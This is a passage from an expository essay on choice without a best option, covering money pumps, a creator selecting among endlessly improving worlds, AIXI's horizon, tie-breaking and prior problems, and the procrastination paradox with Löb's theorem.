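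They examine binding and the idea that Eve might reach a stable decision by deliberating. In their model she starts with a probability, for each piece, that she would take it if she had taken all the earlier ones. She raises the probability when taking the piece looks better and lowers it when refusing looks better. Taking looks worse the more likely she thinks she is to go on to take everything. They prove that this process can come to rest only where every probability is 0 or 1. The resting points include stopping after any number of pieces, such as seven, and taking them all. Some are resting points only because the rule changes each probability in proportion to its size, so a probability of 0 stays at 0 even where Eve would do better to take the piece.

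Their most surprising claim concerns money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent where it started but with less money, even though it was glad to make each trade. Philosophers use it to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. If the tenant who prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A starts with C, she would pay a little to swap it for B, a little more to swap B for A, and more again to swap A for C.

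Eve's preferences contain no cycle, but a money pump works on her too. Suppose, using Meacham's numbers, that she holds a ticket committing her to take every piece, which is worth −9 to her. She pays 1 to exchange it for a ticket to take only the first piece, worth 1/2. Adding the second piece is worth 1/4 to her, so she pays 1/8 for that, then 1/16 to add the third, and so on, faster and faster. Each trade leaves her better off. After all of them, she is again committed to taking every piece and has paid 1.25.

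Bartha and colleagues argue that Eve's preferences have no obvious defect, yet she is as exploitable as the tenant. They conclude that money pump arguments are invalid if binding, deliberation and the other proposed solutions fail. A defender of money pumps could reply that the tenant has lost money after three swaps, whereas Eve is ahead after any finite number of choices and loses only after infinitely many. The defender could then restrict the argument to pumps that end after finitely many steps.

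## A creator with no best world and a randomising machine

Eve and the owner of the wine have to stop somewhere, and their preferences don't determine where. They might stop looking for the right act and look instead for a defensible way to choose an act, such as using a random device. In *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder (1994) apply this idea to an agent with no practical limits.

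Their agent, Jove, knows everything and can create any possible world, but for every world there is a better one. He first rejects the worlds that fall below a minimum standard, such as those in which somebody's life is not worth living. He numbers the rest from the worst upwards, starting at 1. Then he builds a machine that picks a number at random and creates the corresponding world. He presses the button, and the machine picks 777 and creates world 777.

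World 778 would have been better, but the Howard-Snyders claim that Jove may still be morally unsurpassable, meaning that no possible agent is morally better than he is. They were answering philosophers such as William Rowe, who argues that anyone who creates a world when a better one is available could have been a better agent, so there is no perfect creator if there is no best world. Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed note in their survey *God and Possible Worlds* that Jordan Howard Sobel directs a similar argument at the creator's rationality instead of his goodness. In that form, the objection applies to anyone whose options improve without end, not only a creator. Even though no world is the best one to select, Jove's way of selecting a world could perhaps be as good as any other.

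The Howard-Snyders test this by comparing Jove with rivals in the same position. One rival creates nothing, which is worse than creating any of the numbered worlds. Another, Juno, builds an identical machine and gets world 999. The Howard-Snyders deny that this makes her better than Jove, because neither controlled the number. That seems right, since they followed the same selection rule and took the same risks. Yu (2014), in *The Creation of a Surpassable World*, observes that this verdict is easier to accept because the minimum standard has already removed the terrible worlds. If Jove's machine had produced a world of misery, people would be more inclined to blame him. But the fault would be leaving such worlds in the machine, which Juno would have done too.

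### Thor's higher standard

A third rival, Thor, uses no machine and creates world 888. *The Real Problem of No Best World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder 1996) quotes Rowe's version of Thor, who selects 888 over 777 because 888 is better and is not prepared to settle for 777. Jove was prepared to settle for 777, since he left it among the machine's possible results. Rowe concludes that Thor has the higher standard and is the better agent.

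The Howard-Snyders reply that getting a better world can't by itself make Thor better than Jove, because Juno got a better world than Thor and is no better than Jove. So any difference must lie in Thor's reason. But if he rejects 777 because there is a better world, he has the same reason to reject 888. The principle "don't create a world if there is a better one" rules out every world, and Thor can create 888 only by ignoring it. Their 1996 paper presents this as a dilemma. If Thor has a reason for refusing every world below 888, it must not be frivolous (such as liking the number), must not be one that Jove already used in sorting the worlds, and must not count equally against 888. If he has no reason, his cut-off is as arbitrary as anything Jove did.

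This argument defeats a Thor who rejects 777 merely because something beats it, but it is much weaker against a Thor with a fixed cut-off. He can follow the rule "Accept nothing below 888" without contradiction, because it permits 888. The cut-off is arbitrary, but an arbitrary rule can still have better results than another rule. As Kraay (2006) points out in *God and the Hypothesis of No Prime Worlds*, Rowe later changed the story in this direction. In the new version Thor also has a machine, but he first rejects worlds 1 to 800, and the machine then gives him 888. Thor's rule can produce nothing worse than world 801, whereas Jove's can produce world 1. If the machines are otherwise alike, anyone who prefers better worlds would rather Thor's rule were used.

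Edward Wierenga tried to block this comparison by supposing that there is no lowest acceptable world either. Worlds ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on might lie below world 1, all of them acceptable, and Jove and Thor would then both reject infinitely many acceptable worlds. Kraay answers that the same reasoning would make the numbers 1 and 800 equivalent, since each has infinitely many such numbers below it and infinitely many above.

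The Howard-Snyders also argue that there may be only finitely many defensible standards, in which case Jove can use the highest and Thor cannot use a higher one. They see no reason to think that principles like "no pointless suffering" keep getting stricter without end. Yu thinks that anyone who denies that there is a best world must accept that they do, because standards rest on the same kinds of property that rank the worlds, such as happiness. If those properties have no maximum, there is no highest standard. Jove then needs a second standard to select the first, a third to select the second, and so on, so he never presses the button.

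Yu's first step seems too quick. A world can fully satisfy the standard "everyone's life is worth living", because the number of miserable lives cannot fall below zero, and still get better with every happy person added. So the worlds could improve for ever even if standards of this kind ran out. Yu replies that we could also rank worlds by a property they either have or lack, and that the worlds with the property might then count as unsurpassable. But those worlds would be equal only in that respect. Yu is right about standards for overall goodness, though. Once Jove has applied every principled standard he can think of, he can still reject the first 800 of the remaining worlds, or the first 801, and standards of that sort never run out.

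The Howard-Snyders discuss a similar agent, Jac, who discards the worse "half" of the acceptable worlds before using the machine, though it is unclear what "half" means in an endless list. They object that if he has enough reason to do this once, he has enough reason to do it again, and so he will never create anything. This is a good objection to a rule of always discarding more, but it doesn't show that discarding once and then stopping is no better than not discarding at all.

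### Can the machine be fair?

In a footnote, the Howard-Snyders admit that they do not explain how the machine works. Many readers will assume that it gives every world the same chance. Steinberg (2008), in *God and The Possibility of Random Creation*, understands "random" in this way and doubts that anyone could make such a selection from an infinite set. Such a selection is impossible under the ordinary rules of probability.

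Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, explain why. One of the ordinary rules is countable additivity, which says that if separate outcomes can be put in a list, even an endless one, the probability of getting one of them is the sum of their individual probabilities. Under this rule, the whole numbers can't all have the same probability *p*. If *p* is above zero, say one in a million, the first two million numbers have a total probability of 2, but no probability can exceed 1. If *p* is zero, the total for all the numbers is zero, but it should be 1 because the machine is certain to give some number.

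Any ordinary machine must therefore favour some worlds over others. Since the probabilities of worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1, the running total must pass 0.99 at some finite world *N*. The machine will produce one of the first *N* worlds at least 99% of the time, even though there are infinitely many worlds above *N*.

Suppose Jove's machine rolls a fair die with *k* sides until a particular face comes up, then creates the world whose number equals the number of rolls. The average number of rolls is *k*, and the chance of creating a world numbered above *n* is (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*.

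| Sides on the die | Average result | Worlds that cover 99% of results | Chance of a better world than 888 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a coin) | 2 | 1 to 7 | less than 1 in 10^267 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 4,603 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 to about 4.6 million | 99.9% |

Whether Jove is likely to do better than Thor therefore depends on the die. Jove decided roughly how good the world would be when he built the machine, so an observer could learn a lot about the likely result from the number of sides.

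Bruno de Finetti suggested replacing countable additivity with the weaker requirement that probabilities add up over finitely many separate sets. Each number can then have probability zero while the odd numbers together have probability ½. Kerkvliet and Meester point out that extending such a probability to every set of numbers requires a form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Two probabilities can also both look fair and still give the same set different values. For example, 91% of the numbers up to 999 have an odd number of digits, but only 9% of those up to 9,999 do, and the proportion never settles. Kerkvliet and Meester's stricter definition of uniformity gives the set of numbers with an odd number of digits probability ½. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) instead gives each number an infinitesimal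 chance, one that is above zero but smaller than any positive ordinary number.

With a machine that is fair in either of these senses, the chance of getting world 888 or lower is zero or infinitesimal. Yu reports that Jeremy Gwiazda concludes from the infinitesimal version that Jove is morally better than Thor, because Jove is almost certain to create a better world. But Jove would be just as certain to beat any other number Thor could have named. If the machine shows 777, or even a number with a billion digits, another press will almost certainly give a higher one. If Juno presses the button on a separate fair machine, we can start from Jove's number and conclude that hers is almost certainly higher, or start from hers and conclude that his is. Nobody could use comparisons like these to decide when to stop pressing.

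### No best machine

Jove also has to choose among the ordinary machines. With dice, the chance of getting a world above *n* rises with the number of sides, for any *n*. Anyone who prefers higher-numbered worlds should therefore prefer a die with more sides, however much they value each improvement. Since there is always a die with more sides, no die is best.

Kraay (2008), in *Can God Choose a World at Random?*, describes how to improve any randomising machine by adding one to its result. The new machine is just as random and always gives a better world than the old one would have. Repeating this step can make choosing a machine almost the same as naming a world. For example, if Jove tosses a coin until it lands heads and adds 770 to the number of tosses, he will get a world from 771 to 777 more than 99% of the time.

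If Jove chooses by expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, randomising is usually worse than choosing a world directly. Suppose that world *n* is worth *n*. The 1,000-sided die then has an expected value of 1,000, so he would do better to create world 1,001. For any machine with a finite expected value, some world is worth more.

Some machines have an infinite expected value. Suppose Jove plays the St Petersburg game. He tosses a coin until it lands heads, and creates world 2 if this takes one toss, world 4 if it takes two, world 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (2 × ½, 4 × ¼, 8 × ⅛), so the total is infinite. This machine therefore has a higher expected value than any world or any machine with a finite average, but the probability that it produces a world worse than world 888 is 511/512.

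The randomising machine isn't the best one possible either. Suppose Jove builds a second machine that adds a million to every result. Its expected value is still infinite, so the two machines tie by that measure, even though the second gives a better world after every possible run of tosses. If he accepts the tie, he ignores a guaranteed improvement, but if he counts the improvement, he again has an endless series of better machines.

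The St Petersburg machine also causes a problem after Jove has used it. Any world it selects has a finite value, while another press has an infinite expected value. If he can reject the result and try again, he always will, and he will never create anything. Kraay mentions in a note that Jove seems to have as much reason to use the machine's second or third result as its first, but is not convinced that this point is decisive. For this machine it does seem decisive, unless Jove can bind himself to the first result. In the Howard-Snyders' story he can, because the machine creates the world as soon as it selects the number. He ends up with a world because he cannot reconsider after pressing the button, so a machine that always selected 777 would have worked just as well.

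### From acts to rules

Kraay concludes that Jove can defensibly choose at random only if exactly one randomiser is available, which Kraay finds extremely implausible because randomisers are easy to modify. If there are several, Jove has to select one. Selecting it at random requires another randomiser, and then another to select that one. Selecting it in any other way requires a sufficient reason, which Jove lacks because some other randomiser is at least as good. Lloyd Strickland, writing about worlds that tie for best, proposed running all the best randomisers and taking the world that came up most often. Kraay objects that there might never be a clear winner, and that pooling the results is just another procedure that Jove has no special reason to use.

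Even a single machine would not be enough if it had a finite average and Jove could also name worlds himself, because he could name a world better than that average.

The Howard-Snyders foresaw the regress. They answer that Jove may pick a machine for no reason, since otherwise he will create nothing. They agree that he could pick a world in the same way. The randomiser, they write, "has served its purpose", and Jove would have been no worse if he had simply created world 777. Grover (2003), in *This world, ‘Adams worlds’, and the best of all possible worlds*, thinks this is unfair, because the argument was persuasive mostly because of the machine. We excused Jove for getting a worse world than Juno because the number was beyond his control, and it isn't clear what would be beyond his control if he picked 777 himself.

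Grover is right that the excuse no longer applies. But Jove still has a defence that doesn't depend on luck, the same one available to a person who names a number on an endless menu. Every option has a better alternative, so having one can't count against 777 in particular.

Moving from acts to rules helps when some rule is best, as it did for Fred, who was indifferent between single answers but not between strategies. Jove has no best rule, for the same reason that he has no best world. For any rule that ends with him creating a world, however many dice and standards it involves, the rule "do the same, but create the next world up" is better. By thinking about rules, he can at least see that he should avoid "keep moving to a better world", which looks sensible at every step but creates nothing.

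The regress would be fatal only if Jove needed a sufficient reason for preferring his rule to every other. By that requirement, Buridan's ass should starve between its two piles of hay. Jove can end the regress at any level by just picking, so he may as well pick a world at the first. In the final note of the 2008 paper, Kraay doubts that "just picking" differs from randomising, and suspects that people will have grave concerns about the perfection of a creator who does it. In the first doubt, Kraay confuses being arbitrary with being random, since an agent might pick 777 out of a fixed habit that anyone could predict. The second may be fair if perfection means having a reason for everything, but then no agent in Jove's position could be perfect, and we couldn't infer from his failure anything about how well he had selected.

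We can still criticise selection rules. Van Inwagen (2024), in *Improvable Creations*, imagines that the Devil has multiplied the chance that Susan's son will come to a bad end by a large factor he keeps secret. He offers to divide the chance by any number she names. Whatever she says, a larger number would have been better, and van Inwagen thinks it obvious that this has no bearing on whether she is a perfect mother. The mere existence of a larger number does seem irrelevant. But if Susan said "two", we would think less of her, because she could have said "a trillion" just as easily and had good reason to. If she said "a trillion" and another mother said "two trillion", we would probably conclude only that they had different habits in naming numbers.

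Rowe's argument does not allow for this difference. *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds*, a 2006 paper on Rowe's principle, points out that doing something less good than one could may mean either acting less well or bringing about less good consequences. In *Ever Better Situations and the Failure of Expression Principles*, Zimmerman (2018) argues that Rowe has to assume that, at least in ideal circumstances, the goodness of the outcome an agent chooses perfectly reflects the agent's own goodness. Zimmerman also argues that such assumptions can be expected to fail for anyone who can face an infinite range of options. So Thor's 888 is better than Jove's 777, and a cut-off at 800 is better than a cut-off at 1, but neither fact is enough to show that Thor cares more about creating a good world.

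Grover adds a character, Freya, who has none of these difficulties. She is good and wise but not omnipotent, and the best world she can create is number 1,000. She has a best option and takes it, so she needs no machine or arbitrary cut-off. Her world is better than Jove's, Juno's or Thor's, and the limit of her power determined its number.

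## An ideal learning agent with no fixed horizon

Freya has a best world to create because her power is limited. Likewise, an agent that collects rewards over time may have a best plan only because its time is limited. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter ran into this problem with AIXI, which he introduced in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn about any environment and earns as much reward as it can. No computer can carry out the calculations AIXI requires, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still describes it as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

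AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it performs an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its policy can depend on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards.

Before AIXI observes anything, it gives a starting weight, called a prior, to every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI updates the weights by the usual rules of probability as observations come in. For each action it could take now, it then calculates the total reward it can expect if it acts as well as possible afterwards, and it takes the action with the highest total.

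The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent counts in that total. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls the choice of horizon the model's "only significant arbitrariness". If people were going to run the agent for exactly *m* steps, it should count the rewards up to step *m*. But they rarely know *m* in advance, partly because how long they run the agent depends on how well it does.

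### The agent that never takes its holiday

Hutter argues against letting the agent count all future rewards, however distant, with an example headed "Immortal agents are lazy". Suppose that every √*l* consecutive days of work earn *l* days of holiday, so that 10 days of work earn 100 days off. Each day of earned holiday brings a reward of 1. Days of work and unearned days off bring no reward.

Because the length of the holiday grows with the square of the number of days worked, one long stretch of work is better than several short ones. An agent that repeatedly works for 2 days and takes 4 off spends two-thirds of its life on holiday. An agent that knows it will live for *m* days can do better by working for the first *s* days and taking the remaining *s*² off, where *s* + *s*² = *m*.

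| Lifetime in days | Days of work | Days of holiday (total reward) | Share of life on holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| No end | All | 0 | 0% |

The last row comes from letting *m* grow without limit. On day 11, the agent with 110 days to live is already on holiday. An agent with 132 days (11 of work and 121 of rest) is still at work, and so is any agent with a longer lifetime that the periods of work and rest fill exactly. On day *k*, every such agent with a lifetime of at least *k* + *k*² days is working. An agent with no last day therefore works every day and earns nothing, which is the worst possible result.

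This is the discontinuity at infinity that Bartha and colleagues found in Satan's apple.

An immortal agent does have good plans. It could work 1 day and rest 1, work 2 and rest 4, work 3 and rest 9, and so on. After 10 rounds it would have worked 55 days out of 440, and after 100 rounds, 1.5% of its days. Its average reward per day would approach 1, the highest possible. But Hutter points out that average reward is a poor guide for an immortal agent, because nothing it does in any finite period changes the long-run average, not even wasting a million days before starting the plan.

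Hutter proposes a rule for an infinite horizon that always gives an answer if the agent has finitely many acts. The agent finds the best act to take today for each possible lifetime, and keeps only the acts that are best again and again as the lifetime grows. At least one act always remains. If several remain, the agent may take any of them, such as the first in alphabetical order.

In the holiday example, the only act left each day is the worst one, continuing to work. The alphabetical rule therefore makes no difference, and the bad choice results from taking the limit.

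In other cases the alphabetical rule does decide. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons on its first day and makes no further decisions. The left button gives a reward of 2 on every even-numbered day. The right button gives 1 on day 1 and 2 on every later odd-numbered day. Left's total is 1 higher than right's after any even number of days and 1 lower after any odd number. Both acts therefore survive, and the agent presses left because L comes before R. The choice makes little difference, because the two totals never differ by more than 1.

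The holiday agent's mistake resembles Fred's. Each day's act is part of the best plan for every sufficiently long lifetime, but the policy they make up isn't best for any lifetime.

A very large finite horizon avoids the mathematical problem but may not help much in practice. Hutter gives 2^(2^16) steps as an example of a large horizon that is simple to describe. In the holiday example, an agent with a lifetime of about that many days would work for roughly 10^9,864 days before its first day off. An observer could not distinguish it from the agent that works forever. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would be a minor matter or a central problem for planning in any AI system. He suspected that an infinite horizon would cause no harm in environments whose events are less closely linked across time than in this example, but had no proof.

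### Other ways to set the horizon

Discounting gives the holiday agent a best plan, as it did for the owner of the wine. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, its best plan is to work for 11 days, rest for 121 and repeat. With a factor of 0.999, it should work for 35 days and rest for 1,225. Hutter objects that the factor just replaces one arbitrary time scale with another.

Hutter also considers an agent that looks about as far ahead as it has already lived, much as people of 40 seldom plan for more than the next 40 years. This avoids fixing a number of steps in advance, but the designer must still choose the ratio of future to past. Hutter himself prefers a discount whose effective horizon grows faster than any computer program could calculate.

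In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from rewards to a wider class of goals and warn that some goals have no optimal policy. Their example is another form of the ever-improving wine. Without discounting, the agent earns 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes a certain action on step *t*, and nothing if it never does.

An optimal policy provably exists if the agent's utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events after a late enough step can change the total only by a very small amount. The example fails this condition because, even after a million steps of waiting, the agent may still end up with almost 1 or with nothing. Discounted rewards meet the condition if the rewards are bounded and the weights on all future steps add up to a finite number.

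*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) assumes discounting of this kind, and defines an effective horizon as the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry no more than a chosen fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 1%, the effective horizon is 459 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and 4,603 for a factor of 0.999. A best policy exists for either factor, but the designer has to choose between them because the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use. Genewein and colleagues agree that tasks of no fixed length have no uniquely optimal trade-off between early and late rewards.

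### Why ties are hard to detect

With a suitable discount function, AIXI has at least one optimal policy, but may have several. Writers on such agents usually spend only a sentence on ties. In a footnote, Hutter suggests taking the alphabetically first option "for definiteness". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which is about mis-specified goals rather than AIXI, lists all possible outcome distributions in a fixed order and takes the first optimal one, then does the same for policies. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter call how an agent breaks ties irrelevant.

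They are right as far as expected reward goes, because tied actions have the same amount of it by definition. But the same paper shows that finding out whether there is a tie can be harder than anything else the agent has to do.

The arithmetical hierarchy measures this difficulty by sorting problems into levels. A problem at the lowest level, Δ1, is computable in the ordinary sense, which means that some program gives the correct answer and stops.

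A problem at level Δ2 is limit-computable, which means a program can keep revising its answer and, after finitely many corrections, the answer will be right and stay right. But the program doesn't indicate when it has made its last correction. For example, to work out whether some other program will ever stop, you can answer "no", start running it, and switch to "yes" if it stops. You will be right in the end, but as long as the answer is "no" you can't be sure of it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

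At level Δ3, a program that keeps revising its answers would also need an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines, for every ordinary program, whether it stops, which no computer can do.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's expected rewards are at level Δ2 if the total includes rewards received before an environment ends. A program can therefore keep improving its estimates of each action's value, and the estimates will converge on the true values. Suppose the left action is worth 0.7 and the right one 0.6. Eventually the estimate for the left action stays higher, and the program's answer remains "left".

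Suppose both acts are worth exactly 0.65. The program's estimates of them may keep swapping order forever, at 0.651 and 0.649, then 0.6499 and 0.6501. A rule such as "if they tie, go left" doesn't help, because the program can't distinguish a tie from a difference too small to have shown up yet. This is why the method for finding an exactly optimal policy is one level higher, at Δ3.

An ε-optimal policy needs only Δ2. Suppose the program keeps its current answer until another action's estimate is ahead by more than 0.01. Once the estimates have nearly settled, each further switch would have to gain almost 0.01, so there can be only a few more. The program ends up with an action that is at most 0.01 worse than the best. (Leike and Hutter's own proof rounds the values to a grid of evenly spaced numbers, which has much the same effect.)

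They call searching for exact ties a waste of resources, since we don't usually mind slightly suboptimal actions. That seems sensible, but it means more choices depend on the selection rule. If left is worth 0.650 and right is worth 0.655, an exact maximiser goes right. The program with a margin of 0.01 may stay with left permanently, just because left was ahead when the estimates were still rough.

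Leike and Hutter construct environments in which the extra difficulty of exact ties is real, not just a weakness of the method. In a simplified version of one, an agent has two buttons and an endless list of computer programs. The right button always gives a reward of 1. The left button gives ½ if the first program on the list ever stops, another ¼ if the second does, another ⅛ if the third does, and so on, so it matches the right button only if every program stops. An agent that breaks ties to the left will therefore press left exactly when every program on the list stops. No program can determine whether this happens for every such list, even if it can revise its answer any finite number of times.

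But an agent that breaks ties to the right just presses right every time. It never needs to look at the list, and it earns exactly as much. In this environment, the tie-breaking rule makes no difference to the reward but decides whether anyone could calculate what the agent will do. "Irrelevant" therefore seems too strong, at least for someone who wants to predict the agent. (For AIXI itself, with rewards counted as above, they prove that Δ3 is high enough but not that so high a level is necessary.)

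### When every policy is optimal

AIXI's prior depends on the length of each program, which depends on the programming language, or technically the reference machine (the idealised computer that runs the programs). For an agent that only predicts, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that no such bound holds for AIXI. Their two main examples are the indifference prior and the dogmatic prior.

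The indifference prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of *m* steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The reference machine treats the first *m* bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each step. If the bit is 1, the machine flips the agent's action before the environment receives it. If the bit is 0, the machine leaves the action unchanged. All keys have the same weight.

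For a lifetime of two steps, the keys are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the agent does 0 and then 1, the environment receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, each with probability ¼. If the agent does 1 and then 1, the environment receives 11, 10, 01 or 00, again with probability ¼ each. The agent therefore expects the same observations and rewards whatever it does. Nothing it observes can change this, because every observation was equally likely under every action. All policies are optimal, and as Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, AIXI's behaviour "only depends on how we break argmax ties". (An argmax tie is a tie for the highest value.)

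How the agent breaks ties may matter a great deal in the real environment. If action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 0 gives none, and the agent lives for 1,000 steps, it receives nothing in its whole life if it breaks ties in favour of the lower number, and 1,000 if it favours the higher. The agent is in the same position as the person in front of the two doors, except that it learns nothing from its choice.

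Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the construction is unnatural, because the machine has no programs of *m* bits or fewer. The machine also has to be built for a particular lifetime. If the agent lives longer and the machine stays the same, the theorem no longer holds.

The dogmatic prior doesn't require a finite lifetime. It can be built around any policy that a program can compute, such as "always do 0". The prior gives most of its weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but never gives any reward again after a single deviation. The rest of the weight goes to the ordinary mixture of hypotheses.

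Suppose the split is about 99% to 1%, and the agent measures value on a scale from 0 to 1. If it deviates, it has a 99% chance of getting nothing, so deviating is worth at most 0.0099, even with a perfect result in the other 1% of cases. The agent will therefore follow the policy if it expects more than 0.01 from it. It will also never find out that the threat is empty, because both hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that never deviates. The agent may try something else only if the policy's prospects become so poor that it has little to lose.

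Under the dogmatic prior, the agent's beliefs make exactly one action optimal at each step until its prospects become that poor. An observer might still confuse it with an agent that has the indifference prior and breaks ties in favour of 0, since both always take action 0.

The sweetening test, which here adds a small bonus for action 1, doesn't distinguish the two agents either. The agent with the indifference prior expects the same rewards whatever it does, so it doesn't expect action 1 to bring the bonus. The agent with the dogmatic prior expects to lose everything if it takes action 1. Both keep taking action 0. The test works for shoppers because they believe the discounted can is cheaper.

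For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter go further and show that for any policy, some prior makes it the only optimal one. So if we know that an agent is AIXI but don't know its prior, we know nothing about what it will do. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory. That seems right, and it means that the prior is a significant arbitrary choice, as well as the horizon.

An older defence of AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" shows that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival to it, there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the first point where they differ.

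### What carries over to built systems

A real program works with limited precision, stops after a limited time and returns whatever it has by then, so the results about ties don't mean that real AI systems get stuck on impossible calculations. When the program stops may determine which action it takes, and AIXI doesn't cover this. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's ideal policy maximises reward without taking the agent's own computation into account.

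The results about priors show that bad priors exist, not that anyone is likely to build an agent with one. The indifference prior would be especially hard to produce by accident. But limiting an agent's computation doesn't fully protect it from bad priors. Leike describes a third, the Gödel prior, that stops AIXI*tl* (a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length) from taking any action.

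The mechanism behind the dogmatic prior is easier to imagine in a real system. An agent that wrongly expects an untried action to be disastrous won't try it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point that AIXI with a bad prior may never learn to act optimally.

More exploration can help. Thompson sampling, one method that Leike analyses, draws a single hypothesis at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that its value approaches the best possible in the long run. But the designer still has to decide how far ahead the agent looks, and the result places almost no limit on what the agent does in the short run.

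Pessimism about the unfamiliar can also be useful. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) resembles AIXI, and it can never rule out that something new will bring the lowest possible reward from then on. At some steps it lets a mentor act in its place, and the share of such steps shrinks towards zero over time. The same expectation that keeps an agent following a bad policy under the dogmatic prior keeps this agent from reckless experiments.

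Genewein and colleagues see a significant gap between AIXI and current AI systems. They suggest that training a large model to predict huge amounts of text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's universal prediction, but leave open how closely the decision-making of today's agents resembles AIXI's planning. They also think that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and that the remedy may be to train on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This would make a strange prior less likely to persist, but training data can't correct an expectation about what an action leads to if it contains no evidence of the action's results.

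The horizon carries over most directly. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) built an approximation of AIμ in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. AIμ is a relative of AIXI that already knows how its environment works, so no prior could affect the results. At each of 200 steps, the agent could either take a reward of 4 at once or continue towards a reward of 1,000 that took six steps to reach. It planned by sampling possible futures, and in most of the experiments it looked 10 steps ahead.

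With a discount factor of 0.4 or less, the agent always took the small reward and collected 792 in total. With 0.6 or more, it always went for the large one and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the two policies had similar values there and that the search wasn't accurate enough to tell which was better.

On their figures, though, the values differ considerably. At 0.5, going for the large reward is worth about 32 and taking the small one for ever is worth about 8. The difference becomes small only in the search, which divides values by 10,000 (10 steps times the largest reward) when selecting which futures to explore, and so reduces it to about 0.0024. The agent's preferences, as its designers specified them, ranked one policy best, but sampling error still seems to have determined what the agent did.

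Lamont and colleagues also tried hyperbolic discounting, under which an agent's preference between two future rewards can reverse as the rewards get nearer. At one setting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start on the large one, so it never started. Unlike the owner of the wine, whose preferences never change, this agent keeps abandoning the plan it preferred one step earlier.

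With a third type of discounting, the agent looked further ahead as it got older. For about 100 steps it took only the small reward. Then it began to collect the large one occasionally, then more often, and by the end it pursued only the large one. Its discount function and environment stayed the same throughout, but someone who watched only the first 100 steps would have had no reason to expect the change.

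## A program that must press a button at some time

In the procrastination paradox, a program never acts even though its preferences stay the same, whereas an agent with hyperbolic discounting can put off a large reward for ever because its preferences keep changing. The program's goal is that it, or a later version of itself, press a certain button at some time. Pressing the button in a thousand years meets this goal as completely as pressing it today.

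The paradox comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is a short note on the theorem behind it, which Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had proved. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) then worked out a version for programs that can rewrite their own code. Such a program has to treat its future self as part of the world, and needs some assurance that its future self will act well. In the paper's model, only a formal proof counts as assurance.

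At each step, their agent has a fallback act, which here is pressing the button. A separate component, the suggester, can propose a different act with a proof that this act is at least as good as the fallback. If the agent finds the proof valid, it performs the proposed act. Otherwise it presses the button. The only alternative to pressing is waiting, which leaves the agent in exactly the same situation at the next step. So the agent presses only if it gets no valid proof that waiting is at least as good.

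The proof in favour of waiting goes like this.

1. If the agent waits today, an identical program will face the same decision tomorrow.
2. That program will either press the button or wait.
3. It will wait only if it has a proof that waiting is as good as pressing, and therefore that some later version will press.
4. Whatever it proves is true.
5. So some later version will press the button in either case, and waiting today is as good as pressing today.

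The agent therefore waits. The next day's program goes through the same five steps and waits too, and so does every program after it.

### Löb's theorem

The mistake is in step 4. Mathematicians who work in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, generally believe that whatever they prove in it is true, but the agent has to prove step 4 inside the system of axioms it is using. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits when it can do this. For any statement *P*, if a system that includes ordinary arithmetic proves "if this system proves *P*, then *P*", it also proves *P* itself.

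This causes no problem for a statement that the system can prove anyway. But suppose *P* is "2 + 2 = 5". A system that proved "if this system proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" would, by Löb's theorem, also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. It would then be inconsistent and could prove anything. A consistent system therefore cannot prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it.

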